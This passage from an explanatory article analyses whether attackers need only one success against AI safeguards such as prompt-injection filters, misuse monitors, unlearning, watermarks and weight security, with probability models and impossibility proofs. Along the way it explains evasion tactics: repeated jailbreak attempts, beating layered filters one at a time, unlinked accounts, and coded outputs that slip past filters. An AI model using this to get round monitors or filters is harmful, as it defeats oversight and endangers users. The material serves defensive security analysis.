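# Does the attacker need only one success? The attacker-defender asymmetry argument across AI safeguards

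## The argument, its origin and the five safeguards it is applied to

The attacker-defender asymmetry argument (the asymmetry argument) is the security claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender must stop every attempt. People in computer security usually call it the defender's dilemma. Its best-known wording is a threat made after a bombing, and it now comes up often in debates about whether AI companies can keep people from misusing, tricking or stealing their models.

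Whether the argument holds matters a good deal because AI safeguards make mistakes. Suppose a filter, a check that blocks an input or output before it takes effect, stops 99 attempts in 100. It is nearly worthless against someone who can try a thousand times without penalty, but it may be rather good against someone who gets one try or loses their account after the third.

An attempt is one try at getting past a safeguard, such as one prompt, one edited image or one intrusion. The attack success rate in a study may be either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The difference matters because a 1% success rate per attempt can mean near-certain success per target over many attempts. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases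 that a safeguard wrongly flags. It limits how strict any defence can be, because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack but is useless.

### From the Brighton bomb to the defender's dilemma

On 12 October 1984 the Provisional IRA bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The explosion killed five people and left Thatcher unhurt. The IRA then issued a statement, in effect addressed to her, that included the words "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always" (quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*).

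People quote the line far more often than they mention what happened next. Patrick Magee had hidden the bomb behind a bath panel more than three weeks before it exploded, and he left a partial palm print on the hotel's registration card. Police matched the print in January 1985, and in June they arrested Magee and four other IRA members in Glasgow. In the flat they found a list of places the group meant to bomb that summer, which led them to a bomb in a London hotel whose timer was already running. So the IRA also needed to be lucky more than once. Detection after the fact (finding an attack once it has succeeded, in time to limit harm, repair the flaw or act against the attacker) protected the next targets, but it would not have helped Thatcher if the first bomb had killed her.

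The IRA also appears in an early numerical version of the argument. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, imagines a version of Windows with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the IRA and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian defends the British Army's computer and has 10 million hours. After a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only 10%, so Brian probably loses despite having 10,000 times the resources. (Anderson's inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and 1%, so his error overstates the defender's chances.)

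Brian, the defender, loses because there are so many flaws that two testers rarely find the same one. Anderson considered three possible ways around this problem. Perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security, but then Paddy, the attacker, needs a hundred helpers. A single fix might remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler might for a common kind of memory error. Or the engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely, which Anderson thought commercially unlikely.

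By the following year the idea had a textbook statement in *Writing Secure Code*, a Microsoft Press manual by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc. Its section "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma" has four principles, which are listed in the table of contents on the publisher O'Reilly's site. The first is that the defender must defend all points while the attacker picks the weakest. The others are that the defender can prepare only for known attacks, must stay vigilant all the time, and must play by the rules. Only the first is the asymmetry argument proper, though people tend to treat all four as one argument.

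People have since applied the same reasoning to AI largely unchanged. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that deploy AI, assumes that each new AI-enabled entry point can be harder to defend than the last, because an attacker needs only one intrusion while the firm has to protect every node.

### The intruder's dilemma

Many professional network defenders think the saying is wrong. Richard Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, reversed it: "The defender only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence". An intruder inside a network leaves many traces, and more as the intrusion spreads, and any one of them can start an investigation. Later retellings often drop Bejtlich's condition that the defender must be able to see what happens on the machines. Security teams frequently cannot, because other departments own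 the machines.

Two years later, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three employees of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, turned the point into a method in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called a kill chain. The intruder researches the target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, uses a flaw to run code, installs a back door, opens a channel to an outside server, and only then steals or damages anything. Every stage has to work, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain".

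In the asymmetry argument, each new attempt gives the attacker another chance to succeed. Hutchins and colleagues treat repeated attempts as a liability for the attacker, because the defender learns from every failure. They illustrate this with one group's three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and found a previously unknown exploit in what they had caught. In March the attackers sent the same exploit in new packaging and by a new route. This got past the defences that had worked in December, but defences at a later stage still stopped the attack. By June the defenders had protection at every stage from the building of the file to the outside channel. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders". Their conclusion depends on the openly stated assumption that attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure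 because building everything afresh costs too much. That was a reasonable assumption about human crews in 2011.

Alex Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* (2018) objects to the argument entirely on grounds of cost. If a single flaw makes a system insecure, then no large system is secure and there is nothing more to discuss. Gaynor writes that practitioners instead ask how much an attack costs and how much the prize is worth, and that defenders are winning as long as finding and exploiting a flaw undetected costs more than the asset is worth. Dan Guido had made a related point on the Dailydave mailing list in 2014, that attackers also have budgets and can't invest in every possible way in. Gaynor warns that a defence designed to be too expensive for amateurs to beat will fail against a military intelligence service. The cost test also works best on attackers who want money,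 which the people behind the Brighton bomb did not, so it isn't reassuring in every case.

David Bianco (2021), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, examined the beliefs behind the dilemma one at a time, and the list closely matches the four principles in the Microsoft manual. Bianco mainly objects that the saying describes only the moment of entry. A new exploit gives the attacker a foothold, but the attacker must then take a series of further steps without anyone noticing.

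There is little direct evidence on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests in which teams attack each other's servers while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept the service running, the rates of successful defence and successful break-in did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The paper interprets this as near-parity. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, but it does count against a large built-in advantage for attackers.

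The research literature also leans towards attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works cited by 16 review papers on AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang writes that attack claims "need only be existential", so an attack paper has to break only one version of one model, perhaps under favourable conditions, whereas defensive claims are "implicitly universal", and reviewers expect a defence to hold across models and against attackers who adapt. The asymmetry argument therefore also describes how papers are judged, and a long list of broken defences partly reflects that difference in standards.

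### Many routes or many steps

The two camps are mostly describing different situations, and the notation in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) helps distinguish them. It represents an attack as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. Some branches are alternatives, labelled OR. For example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting the door, learning the combination or arranging a faulty installation. Other branches are steps that are all necessary, labelled AND. To overhear the combination, the thief must listen in and also get the owner to say it.

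An attacker who can choose among alternatives pays only for the cheapest one, while an attacker who must complete several steps pays for all of them. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to the next cheapest method. If the bribe were instead one of several necessary steps, the full $60,000 increase would be added to the cost of the attack.

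The defender's dilemma describes the OR case, where any one of many routes is enough for the attacker. The kill chain describes the AND case, where the attacker must complete every step of a single route. Each argument is sound where it applies, but most real systems mix the two. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) divides the defence of an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as sending messages or running code) into three layers: the channel by which text comes in, the model's ability to recognise malicious text, and the block on dangerous actions. An attack normally has to cross all three, and the paper infers that the asymmetry favours the defender. But it also describes the attacker looking for the weakest channel, which makes the first layer an OR case.

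Defenders can also change the shape of the tree. In *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, Lenny Zeltser recommends choke points, which turn many routes into one. An example is a single login service that controls access to all of a company's applications. Defence in depth instead adds steps, because an attack must get past several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says, in the language of accident research, that harm then normally requires the holes in every layer to line up. How much the extra layers help depends on whether their failures are independent, meaning that when one safeguard misses an attack, the next is no more likely to miss it. Two filters trained on the same examples may well share blind spots.

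### The five safeguards

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that the usual AI safeguards all depend on assumptions about what attackers can do and afford, and that these assumptions become less reliable as AI agents improve. The assumptions differ a lot between safeguards, though.

Prompt-injection filters protect people whose AI assistant reads material from strangers. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in that material, such as a web page or an email, that makes the assistant act against its user. The attacker is anyone who can put text where the assistant will read it, and one success is one harmful action, such as forwarding private files. Attackers can often rehearse on their own copy of the product, where the victim sees nothing and the company may not recognise the rehearsal. The company can update the filter afterwards,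 but that does not undo a leak. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes regularly about prompt injection, rejects the common reply that no security fix is perfect. SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database, has a fix that always works when programmers apply it correctly, and if they make a mistake, they can correct it and be fully protected again. Willison therefore criticises filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, writing in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

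Misuse monitors watch the users of a model that a company runs on its own servers. A monitor reviews activity as it happens or afterwards and can lead to a warning, a ban or an investigation. Companies often run it alongside filters that block activity immediately. The attacker is a user who wants help with something like a cyberattack or a weapon, and usually uses a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so it is far more useful to the attacker than a single forbidden answer. Success is hard to define because a serious project needs many answers, and each one gives the monitor another chance to catch the user. Every attempt passes through the company's servers, and the company can close the account and patch the jailbreak, but the user keeps any help they have already received.

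Unlearning changes a trained model to remove certain knowledge or abilities, such as how to make pathogens. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and use to run or alter the model. The attacker is anyone with a copy and some computing power, and one success is a version of the model with the knowledge restored. Attempts happen on the attacker's own hardware, where the developer can't see them. The developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded, and a single person who succeeds can publish the restored model for everyone else.

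Watermarks are hidden statistical or visual signals that mark content as made by AI. Some attackers want to strip the mark from a fake picture or a machine-written essay, and others want to forge it on genuine material to discredit that material. One success means the detector misjudges one item. That does little harm by itself, but a method that works on one image may work on millions. Attackers edit in private, so the provider sees their attempts only if they have to query its detector to check whether an edit worked. In that case, a rate limit, which caps the number of queries in a given time, can slow them down. The provider can change the watermark for future content but can't re-mark what is already in circulation, though journalists or investigators may still expose a fake by other means.

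Protecting model weights is the closest of the five safeguards to ordinary computer security. The attackers are criminals, dishonest employees and foreign intelligence services, and they succeed if they get one complete copy out of the company. To do so, they must gain access, find the files, read them and move a very large amount of data out, all on systems the company owns and can watch. Once the copy is out, the company cannot delete it, and the thieves can take their time removing every other safeguard.

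### Five questions

Whether the asymmetry argument holds for a given safeguard comes down to five questions.

1. Are attempts cheap? AI is pushing the price down. Ben Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, points to the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents took around 17,600 actions in four and a half days. A human attacker has limited time and patience, while agents can abandon thousands of failures and carry on.
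2. Are attempts seen? If they are, persistence gives the attacker away. Investigators could count those 17,600 actions because the agents had left traces. Someone editing an image at home leaves none.
3. How many steps are needed? An attack with one step gives the defender one chance to stop it. With seven, the defender can afford to miss a few, provided the defences don't all fail for the same reason.
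4. Can the flaw be repaired? On a hosted model, a discovered jailbreak may stop working once the company patches it. On a downloaded model it works for as long as anyone keeps the file.
5. Is one success final? A stolen copy of the weights is final. A single bad answer from a chatbot often isn't, and there a defender who loses the first round may still have time to win the second.

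## The probability of success with repeated attempts, layers and detection

In the simplest form of the asymmetry argument, each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. If the attacker makes n attempts, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 1%, an attacker has even odds of at least one success after 69 attempts and about a 90% chance after 230. For any small p, even odds take roughly 0.69/p attempts and a 90% chance takes roughly 2.3/p. A filter that cuts p to a tenth therefore requires about ten times as many attempts, which is a small burden for an attacker with a script. As long as p stays above zero, an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed.

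That conclusion requires strong assumptions. All targets must be equally vulnerable, attempts must be independent, the attacker must recognise a success, and failed attempts must not set the attacker back.

### When some targets are harder than others

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but the share of targets compromised cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

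Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, work out a more realistic version for jailbreaks. A target here is one harmful request, and the attacker keeps sending variants of it until one works. Each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt. These chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The expected share of requests that survive N attempts is then

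Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)),

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. With α = 1 this shrinks to β/(β + N), which is easy to work out by hand. If β is 99, the average chance per attempt is again 1%, but the results soon part company with the simple formula.

| Attempts per target | Success if every target has p = 1% | Success if p varies with an average of 1% |
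|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 69 | 50% | 41% |
| 230 | 90% | 70% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 99% |

The curve flattens because the easier requests tend to succeed early, leaving the harder ones. In this example, a request that has failed 100 times has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding on the next attempt, half its chance on the first. Statisticians call this conditional chance the hazard. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) borrows the concept from medical survival analysis to study AI agents, treating the number of strategies before the first jailbreak as a survival time. Doubling the number of strategies from five to ten increased the share of the harmful work that one agent carried out only from 68% to 73%.

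For large N, the share of requests that have resisted every attempt falls in proportion to N^(−α), which is a power law. Cutting that share to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts at α = 1 and a hundred times as many at α = 0.5. Feng and colleagues find that common jailbreak methods often have an α below 1. Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that a test with one attempt can rank attacks wrongly. A method that makes crude changes to the text did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than a more sophisticated attack on the first try, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

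The success rate after very many attempts depends on the most resistant requests. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show that if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer falls slowly, by a power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer, that share falls exponentially, as in the simple formula. In their experiments, adding a strong attack text moved a small Llama model towards the exponential case, while a stronger GPT model stayed near the power law.

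*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) doubts both the fixed power law and the switch to exponential decline. In its model, the chances of success follow a different, roughly log-normal distribution, so the exponent rises slowly with more attempts. The apparent switch to exponential decline may come from small test sets. Once the attacker has enough attempts to succeed on the hardest request in a set of 400, the remaining failures disappear quickly whatever the underlying law. The model was fitted on up to 100 attempts and predicted results at 10,000, though only for open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

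The disagreement matters when extrapolating from a small test to a large attack, but it matters less for the asymmetry argument because success rates climb towards 100% on either account. A bigger limitation is that this work describes attackers who vary a request at random. An adaptive attacker learns from refusals, so p can rise from one attempt to the next, and the measured success curves for such attackers are steeper.

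### When the attacker can't tell what worked

An attacker who runs 10,000 attempts won't read every answer, so automated attacks use a second model as a judge to pick out the promising ones. The judge can very easily recognise a plain refusal. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, propose answering detected attacks with harmless decoys that look like compliance.

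Suppose the defence misses 1% of harmful answers and replaces the other 99% with decoys, half of which fool the judge. Out of every 1,000 attempts, the judge picks 10 real successes and 495 decoys. Only about 2% of its picks are real, so an attacker who can check one pick succeeds about 2% of the time, and one who can check ten succeeds about 18% of the time. More attempts don't help, because they produce more decoys in the same proportion. In effect, the n in the first formula has become the number of picks the attacker can check.

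When Soosahabi and Namsani replaced refusals with decoy responses in trials with PAIR, an automated jailbreaking program, confirmed successes fell from 5 out of 50 to none. Decoys fail when the attacker can easily check whether an attack worked. For example, an attacker who tricks an assistant into forwarding an email knows it worked when the email arrives.

### Two filters are often worth less than they seem

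Suppose two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is p₁p₂. Otherwise it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. To see why, score each filter 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Both miss when the product of the scores is 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

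If each of two filters misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when their failures are independent and 5.5% when the correlation between them is 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share that both miss, to 1.9%. With one filter, an attacker has an even chance of getting through at least once in about 7 tries. Adding a second filter raises that to 69 tries if the failures are independent, but only to about 12 if their correlation is 0.5.

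A correlation of about that size can arise from one shared blind spot. Suppose 5% of attacks use a language that neither filter learned, so both miss all of them, and the filters fail independently on everything else. If each filter misses 10% of attacks overall, both miss about 5.3%. Adding a third filter with the same gap lowers this only to 5.0%. If all the filters were fully independent, adding the third would lower the share of attacks that get through from 1% to 0.1%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, gives a reason to expect such gaps: a defender that learned from the same data as the code it protects tends to miss the same cases as the builder.

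An adaptive attacker makes this worse, because someone who discovers the unlearned language will write every attack in it, and the filters will miss them all. So ρ depends on the mix of attacks, and a value measured on last year's attacks may be a poor guide to next year's. The same limitation applies to the correlations measured between real safeguards.

The multiplication also fails if the attacker can see which filter blocked an attempt. With two independent filters that each miss 10%, an attacker who can't see this needs about 100 attempts on average. If the first filter's refusals look different from the second's, the attacker can spend about 10 attempts finding wording that passes the first and then, keeping that part fixed, about 10 more on the second. The total is then about 20 attempts, provided the attacker can solve the two problems separately.

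### Many steps, and the risk of a ban

When an intrusion needs several steps, the first formula favors the defender. If the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each of ten steps, and noticing any of them stops the attack, the attacker gets through with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. With the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain, the attacker's chance would be 21%. Over ten steps, a detection rate of only 6.7% per step gives the defender even odds of stopping the attack.

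Blind spots also make this calculation wrong. Suppose half of all intruders know how to hide from every sensor, while the other half face a 40% chance of detection at each step. The average chance of detection is still 20% per step, but just over 50% of attacks succeed.

Detecting a step helps the defender only if it also ends the attack. In the experiments by Talokar and colleagues, an attack counts as a success only if the AI agent completes every phase of a harmful plan, but after a refusal the simulated attacker rephrases and tries the same phase again, for up to ten turns per strategy. If retries carry no penalty, requiring many steps does little more than slow the attacker down.

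On a hosted model they may not be free, because an attempt can cost the attacker the account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to a ban with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. Let W be the attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban. Either the first attempt works, or nothing happens and the attacker is back where they started, so

W = p + (1 − p − q)W, which gives W = p/(p + q).

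At p = 1% and q = 5%, even an attacker with unlimited attempts succeeds only one time in six, because each attempt also gives the monitor another chance to detect the attack. The formula therefore does not include n, the number of attempts.

The asymmetry returns if the attacker can open new accounts. With ten accounts that the company can't link to each other, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%. If the company can link them and one ban closes them all, the chance falls back to one in six.

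How much would an account have to cost to put the attacker off? Each new account brings a one-in-six chance of a prize worth V, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than V/6. In general, a price c deters an attacker who cares about money when

c ≥ Vp/(p + q).

If the prize is worth $6,000, each account must cost the attacker at least $1,000. If each attempt also costs the attacker an amount a, the average account adds a/(p + q) in running costs, and the required price falls to (pV − a)/(p + q). The price can include the value of whatever the attacker gives up to open another account, such as a verified identity or a phone number. But it seems unlikely to get high enough for very large prizes. For a $1 million prize, each account would have to cost about $167,000. Against an attacker seeking a prize that large, a company does better to raise q or get better at linking accounts, though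 a higher q usually brings more false alarms.

A delayed ban also helps the attacker. If the ban comes 50 attempts after the one that triggered it, the attacker's chance of success with a single account rises from one in six to about one in two.

### Limits, repairs and the size of the loss

A rate limit caps n, the number of attempts. If a flaw stays open for T days and the attacker can make r attempts a day, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^(rT). At p = 1% and ten attempts a day, a flaw that stays open for a week gives the attacker about even odds. Repairing it within a day cuts that to under 10%. Halving the repair time has the same effect as halving the rate limit and causes less trouble for ordinary users. Both measures require the defender to control the system. When someone tests an open-weight model at home, only the hardware limits r, and T has no limit. Even on a system the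 defender controls, an attacker with k unlinked accounts gets k times the rate limit.

The number of attackers may grow while a flaw is open. Suppose attacks on the flaw grow at a rate g, so that after t days they are e^(gt) times as frequent, and the defender closes flaws at a constant rate u, so that the chance that it is still open is e^(−ut). The expected total number of attacks is then proportional to the sum of e^((g − u)t) over all time, which is finite only if g is smaller than u. If attacks double every week, for example, flaws have to close within about ten days on average. A few flaws will stay open much longer than average, and if attacks grow too fast, those few make the expected total infinite. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) derives a similar threshold from a more detailed model in which finding a flaw and patching it are separate stages. In that model, attacker activity has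 to grow more slowly than both the discovery rate and the patching rate, so fast patching can't make up for slow discovery.

All of these formulas treat success as a single event, but some successes do more harm than others. If harm grows at h dollars a day until someone notices, an intrusion that lasts D days costs hD. A fraudster who drains $10,000 a day does $300,000 of damage in a month and $30,000 in three days, so noticing ten times sooner reduces the expected loss as much as making the break-in ten times rarer. Other harms happen all at once. If a thief has copied a model's weights, the loss L is the same whether the company finds out that evening or a year later. Many cases mix the two, and the expected loss is then P(L + hD), where P is the chance of a successful attack. Detection after the fact can reduce only the hD part, unless it also makes the next attack less likely.

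### Are there too many flaws to find?

The calculations so far have taken p as given. In Anderson's example, Paddy attacks the British Army's computer and Brian defends it, and the outcome depends on who finds a flaw first. At the corrected rate of 1% a year, Brian needs 69 years to reach even odds of finding the one bug that Paddy knows about, by the same calculation that gave 69 attempts above. Anderson expected Brian to find it within ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. At the corrected rate, however, Brian would know only about a tenth of all the bugs after a decade. Anderson adds that by then Brian will have sent Microsoft so many reports that it ignores them.

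The model assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that the two sides search randomly and independently. Under these assumptions, Paddy's advantage depends on the number of bugs. He finds one a year if there are a million, but would need a thousand years to find one if there were only a thousand, each as hard to find as before. Brian's chance of finding any particular bug is the same in both cases. If defenders could remove most of the bugs, Paddy would therefore lose his advantage.

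Security people have argued for years about whether software flaws are sparse or dense. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites the security expert Dan Geer's argument that if flaws are sparse, each repair reduces exposure, but if they are dense, one more repair is "essentially irrelevant to security". Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) took a position in between, arguing that flaws are sparse in a single program that many people study, such as the browser Chrome, but that the world contains an enormous amount of code and people keep writing more.

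AI has made the optimistic view much more plausible for well-studied programs. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the latest version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier search with a weaker model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now find them all. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Bruce Schneier agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

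*Vulnerability Abundance* argues the opposite, offering as proof a 622-line program that can generate infinitely many distinct vulnerabilities. The proof shows that such a program can exist, but someone built it for that purpose, and it gives little reason to think that Firefox is like it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos, offers a better reason for caution. AI finds memory-safety flaws most easily because they crash the program or set off an automatic checker, so a model can confirm a suspected flaw with almost no effort. No automatic test can confirm a missing permission check, because someone first has to know who was supposed to have permission. Defenders may therefore exhaust one class of flaw and leave another barely touched.

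Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. If a team finds 50 a week and can repair 40, the backlog grows by ten a week and each flaw waits longer. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation in this position. New flaws keep arriving, and its staff sort reports less well when overloaded. The paper concludes that faster discovery is not enough by itself.

AI may also undermine Anderson's assumption that attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities independently. If both sides use the same model, they will probably find many of the same vulnerabilities, so the advantage goes to whoever runs it first and acts on the results. This is a reason to give defenders early access, though it helps much less if attackers have a different model with different strengths.

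### The least careful defender

Many systems have several defenders, and their security depends on how the defenders' efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares the defenders to people building a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on all their work put together, total effort determines security. If the enemy will come over at the lowest point, security depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest counts, security depends on the largest single effort, or best shot.

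Varian assumes that each person weighs the cost of their own effort against their own benefit and ignores everyone else's. In the total-effort case, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work, and the others free-ride. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than their least motivated neighbour, so that neighbour sets the level for the whole city. Adding people then makes things worse, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very costly, though it makes no difference if everyone is identical. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* uses the same three cases to explain why people who say they care about security often don't install protection that is readily available.

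Protecting model weights can be a weakest-link problem. If ten companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Good security at nine of the companies can't make up for poor security at the tenth. The remedy in Varian's model is a required standard of care, with liability for whoever falls below it. Simply making people pay for any failure doesn't generally produce the right effort in the weakest-link case.

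Varian also adds an attacker, whose effort cancels out the defender's. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. Suppose effort costs both sides $1 a unit, while the system is worth $100 to the defender and breaking it is worth $50 to the attacker. The defender has the better ratio, so the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter attacks. If the ratios are reversed, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and still faces attacks. Attacking has no inherent advantage in this model, because one unit of attack is assumed to cancel exactly one unit of defence. Varian's result doesn't refute the asymmetry argument, because it depends on an assumption that contradicts the argument. It does show how much motive and cost can matter when the two sides' efforts are comparable.

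### How much defence deters an attacker

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) combines many of these elements. It first considers whether a defender who keeps finding and repairing flaws will eventually repair them all. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given attack that still works. Suppose also that every repair works and no later update undoes it. The chance that a given attack survives t rounds is then at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance that any survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 10,000 attacks and ε = 1%, about 1,220 rounds give a 95% chance of having repaired everything. Ten times as many attacks would add only 230 rounds.

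Blocking every attack takes far fewer rounds of testing when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round turns up one at random, possibly one that is already blocked. If each repair blocks only the attack that turned up, blocking all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29.

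This favorable result no longer holds when the list of attacks keeps growing, for instance because a model accepts longer and longer conversations. The defender still fixes each attack eventually, but at any given moment some attack may still work, and the attacker may need only one. The assumption that no update undoes an earlier repair is also hard to meet for AI, since further training can weaken safeguards that used to work.

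Majumdar and Chavan then ask what it takes to make an attacker not bother. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the choice. The defender chooses a rate m of finding flaws before anyone exploits them and a rate μ of repairing them after a break-in. The attacker then chooses an amount of effort a and finds flaws at rate ra, where r is how productive each unit of effort is. The chance that the attacker gets there first is

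ra/(ra + m),

which is p/(p + q) again, with rates in place of probabilities.

A successful attacker earns v per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average, so a break-in is worth v/μ. Each unit of effort costs c, which the attacker pays in advance. The first small unit of effort raises the chance of winning by r/m, so it brings in vr/(mμ). Later units bring in less. If the first isn't worth its cost, none is, and the attacker stays away when

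mμ ≥ vr/c.

In the paper's main example, v = 4 and r, c, m and μ are all 1. The left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 4, so the attacker attacks. The attack succeeds half the time. The defender can deter it by quadrupling either rate or by doubling both. If a unit of each costs the same, doubling both is cheaper.

Better defence can also increase attacks, up to a point. With the other numbers unchanged, raising m from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's best effort from 0.75 to 1, because the attacker has to work harder to remain competitive. The attacker's chance of success still falls, from 75% to 50%. A company that counts attacks on its systems could easily mistake the increase for a failure of its defences.

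When deterrence costs more than the harm it would prevent, the defender's best choice is to accept some break-ins and shorten them. In one of the paper's examples, attack effort costs little, and the attacker succeeds 58% of the time whether or not the defender invests in faster repair. The investment reduces the expected time under compromise from 0.58 units to 0.25.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan did not fit them to real attacks. The argument also assumes that the attacker knows how good the defences are and cares about profit. The most important assumption for AI safeguards is that the attacker stops earning once the defender makes a repair. That may be roughly true of a jailbroken account or a hijacked assistant, but it is false for stolen weights. If a theft is worth a fixed sum V whatever happens afterwards, the same reasoning gives the condition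 m ≥ Vr/c. This condition does not include the repair rate, so the defender can deter the thief only by finding the flaws first or by making the attack harder and more expensive.

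## Proofs that some filters and watermarks can always be beaten

The calculations in the last section took the attacker's chance of success as given. For some safeguards, researchers have proved that this chance can't be zero, because at least one attack will get through whatever the defender builds. These proofs are the asymmetry argument in its strictest form, but each depends on assumptions about what the attacker can do, and most don't show how hard the attack is to find or carry out.

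### No filter can judge every program

Filtering for banned words is easy, but companies usually want something harder, such as a filter that recognises malware however someone writes it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can do this perfectly, because of a 1953 result called Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

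The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone had a perfect malware detector. Take any harmless program X, and write a new program that runs X and, if X finishes, encrypts the user's files. The new program is malware exactly when X finishes, so the detector would reveal whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect detector can't exist.

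Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also rules out only a detector that is always right. A filter that blocks every program it can't verify as safe will never let malware through, though it may block a lot of useful software too. The same theorem has always applied to antivirus products. Malware still gets past them, but evading them takes effort.

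### Coded answers and harmless pieces

The second result in *LLM Censorship* covers texts of limited length, so it avoids the problem of infinite memory. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter sees only the model's answer. In the paper's example, a user sends a line from *Animal Farm* with every letter shifted three places in the alphabet, explains how to decode it, and asks for a reply in code.

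For any permitted answer x and any forbidden text y, some reversible code swaps the two and leaves every other text unchanged. If the user has told the model to use that code, an output of x decodes to y, so a filter that doesn't know the code has to block x. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

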